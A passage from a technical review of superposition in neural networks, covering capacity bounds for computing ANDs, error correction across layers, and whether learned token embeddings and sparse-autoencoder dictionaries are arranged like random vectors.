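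Part of this bound comes from requiring each output to have a fixed position. If the order doesn't matter and the network may make some errors, Adler and Shavit prove only that it needs at least a constant times M bits, provided M is at most half the number of possible pairs. That still limits M to a constant multiple of d².

At a width of 4,096, one weight matrix with 16-bit entries holds 268 million bits, enough to specify the order of about 12 million ANDs. Under Garg and colleagues' condition, the same width can store about 6 × 10²⁶ features, with linear probes accurate to within ½ on every input with two active features. Shi and colleagues therefore count separately how many features a model can represent, how many it can read jointly, and how many it can compute.

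### How close a construction comes

Adler and Shavit also give a network that computes M ANDs without error using a constant times √M log M neurons, which is within a factor of √(log M) of the lower bound. It has a constant number of layers and of order M log² M parameters. In the simplest case, where each input belongs to only one AND, it works as follows:

1. Each input feature is stored as ones in a random set of about log M neurons. Averaging over that set gives an estimate of the feature.
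2. Each AND gets its own random set of neurons, which they call an output channel. The first weight matrix estimates the inputs and adds each one to every neuron in its channel.
3. A bias of −1 and a ReLU leave a 1 in the channel only if both inputs are active.
4. The second matrix averages over each channel and writes the result to a new random set of neurons, ready for the next layer.

As written, steps 2 and 4 pass through a list of all the separate features. But reading and writing are both linear, so one can multiply the matrices in advance and use only the d × d products.

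Imperfect estimates of the inputs and overlap between the channels together add noise of order M log² M/d² to each neuron. When d is a large enough multiple of √M log M, this noise is small enough for thresholding to remove. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) also attributes the construction's near-quadratic capacity to thresholding after each stage.

The method needs changes when one feature takes part in many ANDs, because its channels then fill too many neurons. Above M^(1/4) ANDs per feature, Adler and Shavit switch to other codes.

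The restriction to two active features is more serious. Allowing k active features multiplies the required network size by a factor of order k · 2ᵏ · log m. For k = 50, k · 2ᵏ alone is more than 10¹⁶, so we can learn little from the construction about networks in which dozens of features are active together.

### What happens over several layers

Errors in one layer's output carry into the next layer's input and, without correction, can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each AND layer with an error-correction layer, which assigns each feature to about √(d/k) random neurons with random signs. Each neuron adds up the signed estimates of its features and rounds the sum to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase function built from ReLUs.

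If the noise in a neuron is below ⅓, rounding removes it completely. The noise stays below ⅓ as long as m is at most about d^1.5. The only remaining error comes from active features that share neurons, and this error is about as large as in a freshly drawn random code.

A network that alternates the two kinds of layer can run a circuit with m gates per layer using a width of m^(2/3)k², up to logarithmic factors. This works for all but a negligible fraction of sufficiently sparse inputs. The network needs twice as many layers as the circuit, and the circuit's depth can be any fixed power of m.

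*Circuits in Superposition*, a post by Bushnaq and Mendel, sketched how one wide network could run many small networks, or circuits, at once. Its error calculation for several layers was wrong, and the errors in the construction would have grown too quickly. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, by Linsefors and Bushnaq, corrects the calculation and changes the construction.

Suppose T circuits, each w neurons wide, share a network of width d, and k circuits are active at a time. In layer 1, the active circuits spill into the inactive ones and cause an error of about √(kw/d). The weights of the inactive circuits are still part of the network. In layer 2, they process this spillover and pass some of it back to the active circuits as noise. From then on, the error in an active circuit at layer l is about

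√( (l − 1) · k · T · w² / d² ).

For 10,000 circuits of width 4 in a network of width 4,096, with five active at a time, the error is about 0.07 in layer 1, 0.22 in layer 2 and 0.44 in layer 5, up to constant factors. It grows this slowly only because the ReLU blocks the noise in most neurons. A neuron that no active circuit uses has an input at or below zero, and the ReLU keeps its output at zero if the circuits tolerate small errors while inactive. If these neurons passed the noise on, the error would grow about threefold per layer and exceed the signal by layer 4.

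Noise can therefore pass only through neurons that active circuits use, so each circuit can use only a small fraction of the network. Keeping the largest errors small as well limits T to about d²/(k²w²), up to logarithmic factors. This estimate assumes that errors in different circuits are uncorrelated and is not a proof, but it grows quadratically with d, as does the bound from counting parameters.

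### Do trained networks do this?

In an early experiment in 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to compute the absolute values of more features than it had neurons for. Computing one absolute value exactly takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the features were sparse enough, individual neurons helped compute several of the absolute values. But each feature had its own input coordinate, so the hidden layer did not read features in superposition, and there was no later layer in which errors could build up.

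In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model that seemed to compute the ReLUs of 100 sparse inputs with only 50 neurons. Its error was lower than if it had computed 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignored the rest. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) traced this advantage to a noisy connection that carried the input past the neurons. The connection mixed the features slightly, so the network was in effect learning ReLU(x) + Mx for some matrix M. The advantage grew with the size of M and disappeared when they removed M.

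Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) replied with a modified version in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Heimersheim had also worked on the negative result. They removed the connection that caused the mixing and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of the error instead of its square. This penalises large errors more heavily, so ignoring half of the features gives a high loss.

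With squared error, the network still learned only 50 of the 100 features. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that computes only half of them. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron helped compute 10 to 12 features.

To test whether these sets of neurons identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations of one feature to the neurons of another feature that used the same number. The second feature's output was then always the largest.

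Random sets of neurons worked fairly well in its place. A network with five random neurons per feature and only three fitted numbers had 1.9 times the loss of the trained network. Giving each neuron the same number of features and reducing the overlaps between sets lowered the loss to 1.12 times that of the trained network.

This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but on a small scale. The network computes only twice as many functions as it has neurons, with about two active inputs at a time. The inputs are not in superposition. A variant that first embeds them along random, nearly orthogonal directions learns the same solution, but it uses 1,000 dimensions for 100 features.

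Networks use different mechanisms for different tasks. Adler and Shavit report that their output channels also appear in small trained networks. But the networks that Newgas (2025) trained to compute all pairwise ANDs, in *Compressed Computation*, learned dense circuits instead of the sparse ones in the theoretical constructions.

A low average loss can also hide failures. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that a layer with enough gates can get fewer than one in 10²¹ of them wrong on average and still make a mistake on most inputs. A low loss in a toy network therefore does not establish the kind of guarantee that Adler and Shavit prove.

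A network with one hidden layer also avoids the noise that first appears in layer 2. Linsefors imitated this noise by adding random errors to the inputs of small networks during training. Each circuit connected to only a few neurons, as her calculation predicts, but only when the noise was added. She describes the results as preliminary.

For larger models, the evidence is indirect. A network that corrects errors should respond very little to small changes in its activation vector. Heimersheim and Mendel observed this in GPT-2 small, but Hänni and colleagues consider it only weak evidence for error correction.

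## Do learned token embeddings look like random vectors?

Learned token embeddings only partly resemble random vectors. In most of the larger open language models, the cosines between token embeddings cluster near zero, but they vary more than the cosines between random vectors would. Tokens with related meanings have larger cosines, and in GPT-2 a few directions account for far more of the variance than they would by chance. In many smaller models, the average cosine is well above zero. A network can learn language from random or arbitrary input vectors that stay fixed throughout training, though in most experiments it learns more slowly or ends up less accurate.

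### What the random model predicts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and looks up a vector for each one in a table called the input embedding. Looking up token i is the same as multiplying the table by the i-th standard basis vector, so the table is a linear map from n dimensions to d, where n is the vocabulary size. Training starts from random numbers, so at first this map is a random projection.

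If the table stayed random, we would expect the following for Llama 2 7B, a model by Meta with 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions:

1. The cosines average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.016.
2. The largest cosine is near √(4 ln n / d), or 0.10.
3. The embeddings vary about equally in every direction.
4. The cosine between two tokens has nothing to do with their meanings.

To check the third prediction, we can write the table as an n × d matrix E. The eigenvalues of EᵀE/n, which are the squared singular values of E divided by n, measure the variance along d orthogonal directions. For a random table, they follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which places them between σ²(1 − √(d/n))² and σ²(1 + √(d/n))², where σ² is the variance of a single entry (*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, 2026). For Llama 2 7B, that range is 0.41 to 1.84 times σ². An eigenvalue clearly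 above it corresponds to a direction that training has strengthened.

The average cosine between token embeddings can be far above zero but not far below it. If we scale all embeddings to length 1, their average cosine equals the squared length of their mean vector, apart from a correction of about 1/n for n tokens. A component shared by all tokens therefore always shifts the cosines to the right.

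These tests treat each token as a single feature. If embeddings are mixtures of feature directions, as Luisto suggests, an embedding table can fail the tests even if the directions are random. For example, if two token embeddings are each the sum of ten random directions of equal length, and they share five of those directions, their cosine is about 0.5.

### The cosines of 45 open models

In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) computed the cosines between all pairs of input embeddings in each of 45 open models. For each model, Guha defined ε as the mean cosine plus two standard deviations and treated it as the boundary between incidental similarity and meaningful relationships. For random vectors, ε would be 2/√d. The table shows seven of the models, and its last two columns are an addition to Guha's figures.

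| Model | Width d | ε (mean + 2 standard deviations) | Random vectors, 2/√d | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 0.040 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7,168 | 0.059 | 0.024 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 4.5 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 2,880 | 0.230 | 0.037 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 3,072 | 0.999 | 0.036 | 28 |

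The models fall into two classes. In 31 of them, ε is below 0.1 and the cosines cluster around zero. In the other 14, ε is above 0.2 and the mean cosine is typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Even in the first class, ε is 1.4 to 4.5 times its value for random vectors.

Within the first class, wider models tend to have a smaller ε. Guha suggests that they may be giving up capacity for more reliable readout, but notes that few of the models are very wide and that other explanations are possible. Random vectors also become more orthogonal as the width grows, and faster than the embeddings do. Llama 3.1 405B is four times as wide as Llama 3.1 8B, which would halve ε for random vectors, but the measured value falls only from 0.055 to 0.048.

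Nearly all models in the second class are tied, meaning they use the same matrix for the input embeddings and the output vectors that score each possible next token. In models with two separate matrices, a token's input and output vectors are nearly orthogonal. Guha suggests that a matrix loses its near-orthogonal structure when it is used for both purposes. But tying cannot be the whole explanation, since a few tied models belong to the first class and some untied ones to the second. Small width cannot be the whole explanation either, since TinyLlama and Llama 3.2 1B both have 2,048 dimensions but ε values of 0.06 and 0.28.

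The cosines also depend on meaning. Their distribution has a longer right tail than left tail, and much of the right tail comes from variants of one word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". Tokens with related meanings but different spellings, such as "cat" and "dog", are also closer than unrelated tokens, but not as close as variants of one word. Some tokens are the nearest neighbour of ten or more others.

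Guha also tested a well-known analogy by taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman". Excluding tokens that contain "king", "woman" or "women", the 40 tokens closest to the result included both "queen" and "girl". In a random table of 32,000 tokens, any particular unrelated token would be among the closest 40 about one time in 800. A single analogy is weak evidence about how the table encodes meaning, but together with the word variants it rules out a purely random table.

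### Does training pack embeddings better than chance?

Guha concludes that the lemma dramatically underestimates how many nearly orthogonal directions a trained model fits into its space. Guha puts the ε of Llama 2 7B, 0.0645, into the lemma's formula n = exp(ε²d/C). The formula gives about 8 directions with C = 8, and 277 with C = 3.03, a value fitted to the best of 1,000 random draws at each size. Both results are far below the model's 32,000 tokens.

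This argument compares the lemma's ε, which bounds the largest cosine among all pairs, with a measured ε that is the mean cosine plus two standard deviations. If the cosines are roughly normally distributed, about 2 percent of pairs exceed the measured ε, or about 12 million pairs for 32,000 tokens.

Guha compares different quantities for learned embeddings and random vectors, and using the same quantity for both gives the opposite result. For 32,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the mean cosine plus two standard deviations is about 0.031, while the largest cosine is about 0.1. For Llama 2 7B's embeddings, the mean plus two standard deviations is 0.0645, about twice the random value, so they are less orthogonal than random vectors.

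We can apply the original argument to random vectors too. If we insert their value of 2/√d into the formula, d cancels and the result is exp(4/C), or about 4 directions for C = 3.03. By this method, 32,000 random vectors would seem to exceed the limit for random vectors by even more than the trained embeddings do.

Guha then replaces ln n with ln(n/d), which gives

ε = √( C ln(n/d) / d ), with C ≈ 1.29.

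This formula has an average error of about 8 percent on the data used to fit it, compared with 975 percent for the original form. Those data come from sets of 2,000 to 32,000 artificial unit vectors in up to 4,096 dimensions, not from language models. An optimiser adjusted each set for 5,000 steps to minimise the sum of a high power of the inner products, which in effect minimises the largest one.

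For 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives a largest cosine of about 0.025 after such optimisation, a quarter of the value for random vectors. Llama 2 7B's trained embeddings have a typical cosine larger than this. If the mean plus two standard deviations is 0.0645, the root-mean-square cosine must be at least 0.0645/√5, or 0.029.

Guha defines a model's "representational capacity" as an upper bound on the number of available directions, and calculates it using a version of the formula with more parameters. The result for Llama 2 7B is 40 million, which is extrapolated far beyond the 32,000 vectors in the fit. The simpler formula gives about 2 billion for the same ε.

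The capacity estimate is not a true upper bound either. The Reed–Solomon construction from the section on lower bounds, with polynomials of degree at most 4, gives 1.07 billion directions in 4,096 dimensions with no cosine above 0.0625. Guha recommends using capacity only to compare models, because the absolute values depend exponentially on ε². Guha also treats the step from embeddings to features as a hypothesis.

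### How overlaps change with width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied output vectors instead of input embeddings. They wanted to explain why language models' loss, a measure of prediction error, falls so regularly as the models grow. They began with a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model, in which features occur with different frequencies and the network has to reconstruct them from fewer dimensions than there are features.

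When training pushed the length of each feature's vector towards 1, the network represented all the features, and its loss fell roughly as 1/d for a wide range of frequency distributions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that in such a model this scaling holds only above a critical width. Below that width, some features have vectors of nearly zero length.

The more frequent features ended up with vectors longer than 1. The mean squared cosine between these vectors was close to the smallest possible value, about 1/d. In most runs their absolute cosines also varied much less than those of random vectors, so training had spread the directions more evenly than chance would. When a few features were much more common than the rest, the cosines could vary more than those of random vectors, apparently because the common features took up more of the space.

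Liu and colleagues then measured the output vectors of four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, treating each token as a feature. The mean squared cosine roughly followed 1/d, though the data were too noisy to fit a line. The part of the loss that depends on width fell as d^−0.91, close to the toy model's prediction. Shi and colleagues caution that the measurements concern only the output matrix and do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

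These measurements also cannot distinguish a random arrangement from an optimised one because, by the rank argument, when there are many more vectors than dimensions, no arrangement has a mean squared cosine much below that of random vectors. The variation in the cosines could distinguish the two, as it did in the toy model, but Liu and colleagues plot only the mean square for the language models.

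The rule also describes the trend across models better than the size of the overlaps in each one. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which has 896 dimensions, Guha reports an ε of 0.36. The mean squared cosine of its input embeddings is therefore at least 0.026, or 23 times 1/d. If this model uses the same vectors for input and output, as nearly all the others with such a large ε do, its output vectors overlap just as much.

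### Shared directions

A set of embeddings is anisotropic if its vectors point in some directions more than others. The usual measure, which *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) credits to Ethayarajh (2019), is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen tokens. Ethayarajh applied it to activation vectors, which depend on the surrounding text, and found anisotropy across the layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2.

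According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Mu and Viswanath found in 2018 that ordinary word embeddings share a mean vector and a few strong directions, which reflect how common a word is more than what it means. Subtracting the mean and these directions improved results on other tasks.

A shared vector is enough to produce a high average cosine. Adding the same vector of length ½ to many random vectors of length 1 raises their average cosine from 0 to 0.2, and subtracting the mean brings it back to 0. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) reports that Biś and colleagues found this pattern in language models in 2021. After they subtracted the mean vector, the representations were almost isotropic.

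One explanation (Gao et al., 2019) is that the shared vector comes from rare tokens. A rare token is almost never the correct next token, so almost every training step lowers its score by moving its output vector away from the current activation. If the activations share a direction, the output vectors of all the rare tokens drift the opposite way. In a tied model, the input embeddings would drift too, which would fit Guha's observation that high average cosines occur mainly in tied models.

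In other cases, a few coordinates cause the high average cosine. *All Bark and No Bite* finds that a handful of "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine between any two tokens' activations. For example, if vectors have 767 random coordinates of size about 1 and one coordinate that always equals 30, that one coordinate raises the average cosine to about 0.54. But *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) finds high average cosines in a model without rogue dimensions.

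*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) looks for the cause of anisotropy in one part of the architecture, self-attention, which passes information between tokens. Self-attention could explain anisotropy in later layers, but not in the input embedding table, which the model uses before any attention takes place.

Anisotropy is not always harmful. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) lists some studies in which reducing anisotropy improved performance and others in which reducing it did not consistently help. A linear probe orthogonal to a shared vector is unaffected by it, as in the earlier example where every feature direction had the same large entry.

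Anisotropy also differs greatly between models. Of the six recent models compared in *Kronecker Embeddings*, GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times as anisotropic as the next. It also belongs to the second class in Guha's data.

Subtracting the mean does not make a learned embedding table random. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) examines GPT-2's table of 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions after this step. In a random table of that shape, all eigenvalues of the covariance matrix would lie between about 0.77 and 1.26 times σ², the variance of each entry, and a direction with 12 percent more variance than the others would begin to stand out. In GPT-2's table, between 10 and 30 directions clearly stand out.

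The other eigenvalues fit a generalised Marchenko–Pastur law for random vectors that vary more in some directions than in others. This is weak evidence of randomness, because the paper estimates the variances from the same table. Since the table has 65 times as many tokens as dimensions, the law predicts eigenvalues close to whatever variances one puts in.

Random vectors can also have an uneven spectrum if tokens are weighted by frequency. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) assumes that cosines are of order 1/√d, as for random vectors, but predicts a very uneven spectrum because it weights each token by its frequency. If one token makes up 5 percent of a text and all vectors have length 1, that token alone contributes 0.05 to the variance along its own direction, while the average variance over 768 directions is 0.0013. The GPT-2 measurement gives all tokens equal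 weight, so frequency weighting cannot explain its outliers.

### Models with frozen embeddings

Another kind of experiment fixes the input vectors before training and trains the rest of the model. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (Bochkov, 2025), the fixed vectors came from images of each token's written characters. Models with up to half a billion parameters learned about as quickly with these vectors as with a trainable embedding table. When random black and white pixels replaced the characters, the model still learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly.

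Bochkov also claims that frozen embeddings improve reasoning, citing one frozen model that scored 22.3 percent on the multiple-choice test MMLU while its trainable counterpart scored 11.4 percent. Random guessing among the four options would give 25 percent, so neither score is evidence of reasoning.

*Improving Low Compute Language Modeling with In-Domain Embedding Initialisation* (2020) had earlier reported that random input embeddings did considerably worse than pretrained ones once the test included rare words. One plausible reason is that random embeddings don't give similar tokens similar vectors. If "cat" and "Cat" have unrelated vectors, what the network learns about one doesn't automatically carry over to the other, and there are few examples from which to learn about a rare token separately.

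The largest gap appears in a different kind of language model, which adds noise to embeddings and learns to remove it. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) compares several embeddings by their perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the text, where lower is better:

| Embedding | 16 dimensions | 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 25.9 | 28.4 |
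| Frozen, random | 46.5 | 69.8 |
| Frozen, taken from BERT | – | 52.7 |

When each token had its own dimension, which makes all the vectors exactly orthogonal, perplexity was 64.9, so better orthogonality does not close the gap. Since this kind of model has to recover tokens from noisy vectors, the distances between embeddings probably matter more to it than to an ordinary language model.

Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, tested fixed token vectors in language models with about 1.7 billion parameters. Each of the 49,152 tokens had a 16-bit code, repeated 128 times to fill 2,048 dimensions. After 100 billion training tokens, the four models with fixed codes correctly predicted the last word of a passage 42.3 to 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.7 percent for a model with a learned table. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible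 continuation, the fixed-code models scored 51.4 to 53.3 percent and the learned-table model scored 57.8 percent.

At a smaller scale, the difference nearly disappeared. In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026), the average perplexity over three runs was 2.36 with fixed codes and 2.44 with a learned table.

The binary codes are neither random nor nearly orthogonal. They span at most 16 dimensions, and since about half the bits in each code are ones, two plain codes typically have a cosine of about 0.5. A network can therefore learn language from input vectors that overlap heavily, as long as each token has a unique vector.

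Random vectors meet this condition easily because they are nearly orthogonal, and later layers can then learn what each token means.

The success of frozen embeddings shows that a network's input vectors do not need to encode what tokens mean. It does not show that learned embeddings are random. Learned embeddings do better on most tasks, which suggests that training puts something useful into them. The success of frozen embeddings is also weak evidence about superposition, because each input vector represents only one token and training can still arrange the features in later layers freely.

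The results with binary codes also don't show how well a random table of the same size would perform. Bochkov proposes comparing the codes with frozen 16-dimensional Gaussian vectors of the same length, but leaves this to future work.

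## Are the feature directions in trained networks arranged at random?

Feature directions in trained networks are not arranged entirely at random. In small networks whose features are known in advance, training arranges the feature directions in regular patterns, and features that occur together influence each other's positions. In language models, nobody knows the true feature directions. Most of the directions that sparse autoencoders estimate have cosines close to those of random vectors, but related ones form clusters. It is often unclear how much of this arrangement comes from the language model, since the autoencoders start from random directions and find partly different ones in each training run.

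### Regular shapes in toy models

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress m features into d dimensions and then recover them. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The columns of a d × m matrix W served as both the feature directions and the probes, so for a feature vector z and a bias b the output was

ReLU(WᵀWz + b).

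Training adjusted W and b to minimise the squared difference between this output and z.

The simplest way to store two features in one dimension is to give them the directions 1 and −1. Each feature then causes only negative interference in the other, which the ReLU removes, so the network makes an error only when both features are active. This is rare when features are very sparse, because almost every input with any active feature has just one.

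In networks with 400 equally common features and 30 dimensions, the learned features formed small groups. Over a wide range of sparsity, these were pairs pointing in opposite directions, with one dimension per pair. At other sparsities, the features formed triangles and pentagons in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. Different groups tended to lie in orthogonal subspaces, so that features interfered only within their own group. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electrons that repel each other spread out over a sphere. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes the same patterns in terms of the subspaces that features share.

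Random directions would do worse here than opposite pairs. With 60 features in 30 dimensions, opposite pairs give each feature a cosine of −1 with its partner and 0 with the other 58. Random directions would give each feature a typical cosine of ±0.18 with all 59 others. The squared cosines for each feature would then add up to about 2 instead of 1, and half of the interference would be positive, which a ReLU alone does not remove.

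Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that these shapes were partly specific to their toy model. Even in that model, they got clean pentagons only by training each network several times and keeping the run with the lowest loss.

### When the arrangement can look random

The advantage of a regular arrangement over a random one shrinks as the number of features grows. By the rank argument, once there are many more features than dimensions, no arrangement can make the mean squared cosine much smaller than it is for random directions.

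Negative interference also cannot noticeably outweigh positive interference, because the average cosine between so many directions cannot be far below zero. If the features are independent and equally common, moving away from a random arrangement would therefore improve these two measures only a little. Training can still make the cosines more uniform, as it did in most of the toy networks that Liu and colleagues trained.

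Some experiments also show that training leaves much of the arrangement of independent features to chance. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares toy networks that differ only in their random seed, by correlating the cosines between all pairs of class directions in one network with those in another. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions and uncorrelated inputs, the correlation was only 0.17. It rose to 0.25 when the inputs were correlated in pairs and to 0.80 when all inputs were correlated.

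The cosines can be non-random even when the correlation is low. For example, two networks could both form opposite pairs but pair different features. Even so, the result suggests that correlations between inputs largely determine which directions are close together.

### Features that occur together

In the random-projection model, the cosine between two feature directions does not depend on how often the features occur together, but in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues it did. Correlated features tended to be orthogonal, because they would otherwise interfere often. When there weren't enough dimensions for that, correlated features were close together. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

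The cosine alone therefore does not determine how much two features interfere with each other. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) defines an "effective interference" that is zero for features that are never active together, whatever their cosine. For features with values 0 and 1 and directions of length 1, it is the cosine multiplied by the probability that both are active. If two such features are each active on 1 percent of inputs, both are active on 0.01 percent of inputs when they are independent, and on 1 percent when they always occur together. For the same cosine, the effective interference is 100 times as large in the second case.

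Interference can also help a readout. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) calls interference constructive when other active features supply part of the correct value. Suppose two words always occur together and a network stores both in one dimension, each with the direction 1/√2. When both are present, each word contributes ½ to its own readout and the other word supplies the remaining ½. If one word occurred alone, both readouts would be ½.

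The same happens with many features if their values, after subtracting the mean, lie in a d-dimensional subspace. Principal component analysis then finds a matrix W for which WᵀW leaves every such feature vector unchanged. Feature i contributes ‖aᵢ‖²zᵢ to its own readout, so the interference from the other features must be exactly

(1 − ‖aᵢ‖²) zᵢ.

This solution also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of its feature directions add up to d, compared with m if each of the m features had a direction of length 1. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, therefore favours solutions with constructive interference.

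Real text does not fit exactly into so few dimensions, so Prieto and colleagues tested how well the idea applies to it. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of 1.6 million Wikipedia passages and trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues to compress these lists. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed visible clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay.

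In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. Neighbouring months occur together more often in the text, and principal component analysis of the text alone gives the same circle. No two of these directions were orthogonal, but a linear readout still explained 98 percent of the variance in which months were present.

Vompa's example of "Christmas" and "December" also appeared in this network. "December" raised the readout for "Christmas", but when all twelve months occurred together, their contributions nearly cancelled. "Beatles" depended even more on its context. The network could hardly recover the word when it was the only one in the input, but the surrounding words improved its readout in 81 percent of the passages that contained it. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the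 false signal.

This breaks the independence assumption behind the bounds for a fixed input, because the contributions of words on one topic can all have the same sign instead of partly cancelling.

Prieto and colleagues describe their setting as deliberately simple, and they have no complete theory of when a network relies on constructive interference rather than on filtering by the ReLU. Their network only has to reproduce a list of words, while a language model uses its features to compute something else. But their results show that ordinary word statistics are enough to produce an arrangement of features that a random matrix would not produce.

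### How a sparse autoencoder estimates feature directions

Looking at single neurons is not enough to determine how a language model arranges its features. Superposition can make a neuron respond to several unrelated features, but Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) note other causes in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. The features may be rotated relative to the neurons, or noise during training may favour redundant storage, as Marshall and Kirchner argued in 2024.

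Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder on a network's activation vectors. Its encoder computes a long vector from each activation vector and sets most entries to zero, for example by keeping only the 64 largest. Each entry, called a latent, has its own direction in activation space, and the decoder reconstructs the activation vector by adding up these directions, each weighted by its latent's value. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the reconstruction accurate while few latents are active. The decoder's directions, together called a dictionary, are the estimated feature directions. The encoder's weights act as probes, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that they typically differ from the decoder's directions by 24 to 50 degrees.

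### Cosines and clusters in the dictionaries

Most pairs of dictionary directions are about as orthogonal as pairs of random vectors. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) compared the cosines between dictionary directions with those between the same number of independent Gaussian vectors. The two distributions were similar, but the dictionary's had slightly more large cosines and was shifted slightly towards positive values.

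Groups of related features are among the exceptions to random arrangement. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) examines latents that respond to informal language in several languages. In one layer, the average cosine between these latents was 4.3 times their average absolute cosine with randomly chosen latents, and in another it was about 7.9 times. The average cosine within the group was only about 0.065 in the first layer, so related directions can still be far from parallel. The randomly chosen latents had an average cosine of about 0.001 with each other, which rules out a strong component shared by all directions but not smaller clusters.

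An autoencoder's dictionary usually starts out random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) observed that the training loss levels off early, when the dictionary directions are still near their starting values. Cosines close to random could therefore result from training that hardly moved the dictionary, rather than from the language model. Clusters are better evidence about the language model or its text, because independent random starting directions would not group by meaning.

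### Dictionaries that stay random

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders can find the true directions by using the random-projection model to generate artificial activation vectors. The vectors were built from a set of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. When all features were equally common, an autoencoder that kept the 20 largest latents for each input recovered 99.9 percent of the directions. But a variant that applied the limit to whole batches of inputs recovered only three of the 3,200 to within a cosine of 0.8, although its reconstructions explained about 67 percent of the variance.

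When some features were much more common than others, the best autoencoder recovered 43 percent of the directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent. They found mostly the common features. An accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the dictionary shows how a network arranges its features.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on the language model Gemma-2-2B. In some, they fixed the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights at random values and trained the rest. In others, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine with its random starting value had to stay at 0.8 or above. The table gives the share of variance explained, the accuracy of classifying texts with a single latent, and a score for how well one fact in the model can be changed without affecting others. The first column is for a different type of autoencoder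 from the other two.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Accuracy with one latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | – | up to 0.78 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The dictionary that stayed near its random start came close to the fully trained one, but it is much less random than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which left up to 36 percent of its squared length free to change. Among 73,728 uniformly random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to a given target has a cosine of only about 0.09 with it. Moving that direction toward the target as far as the limit allows raises the cosine to about 0.67, so the dictionary could still adapt to many of the model's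 features.

Fixing the decoder completely affected the reconstruction much more. The accuracy with one latent did not change, but this test depends on when latents are active, which is determined by the encoder, and the encoder was still trained. With a random encoder, the accuracy was still 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a topic by chance.

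These results show that an autoencoder's dictionary can score well on the tests without having found the model's own features. They are not evidence about how features are arranged in Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than of sparse autoencoders themselves.

### Dependence on the training seed

Training several autoencoders on the same network shows how much of a dictionary depends on the autoencoder's random start. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They then paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine between partners. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder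 vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with cosines of at least 0.7.

Only 42 percent of the latents were shared between runs. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Autoencoders with more latents overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Many of the latents that appeared in only one run still had a clear meaning, so a single autoencoder probably misses features that another would find.

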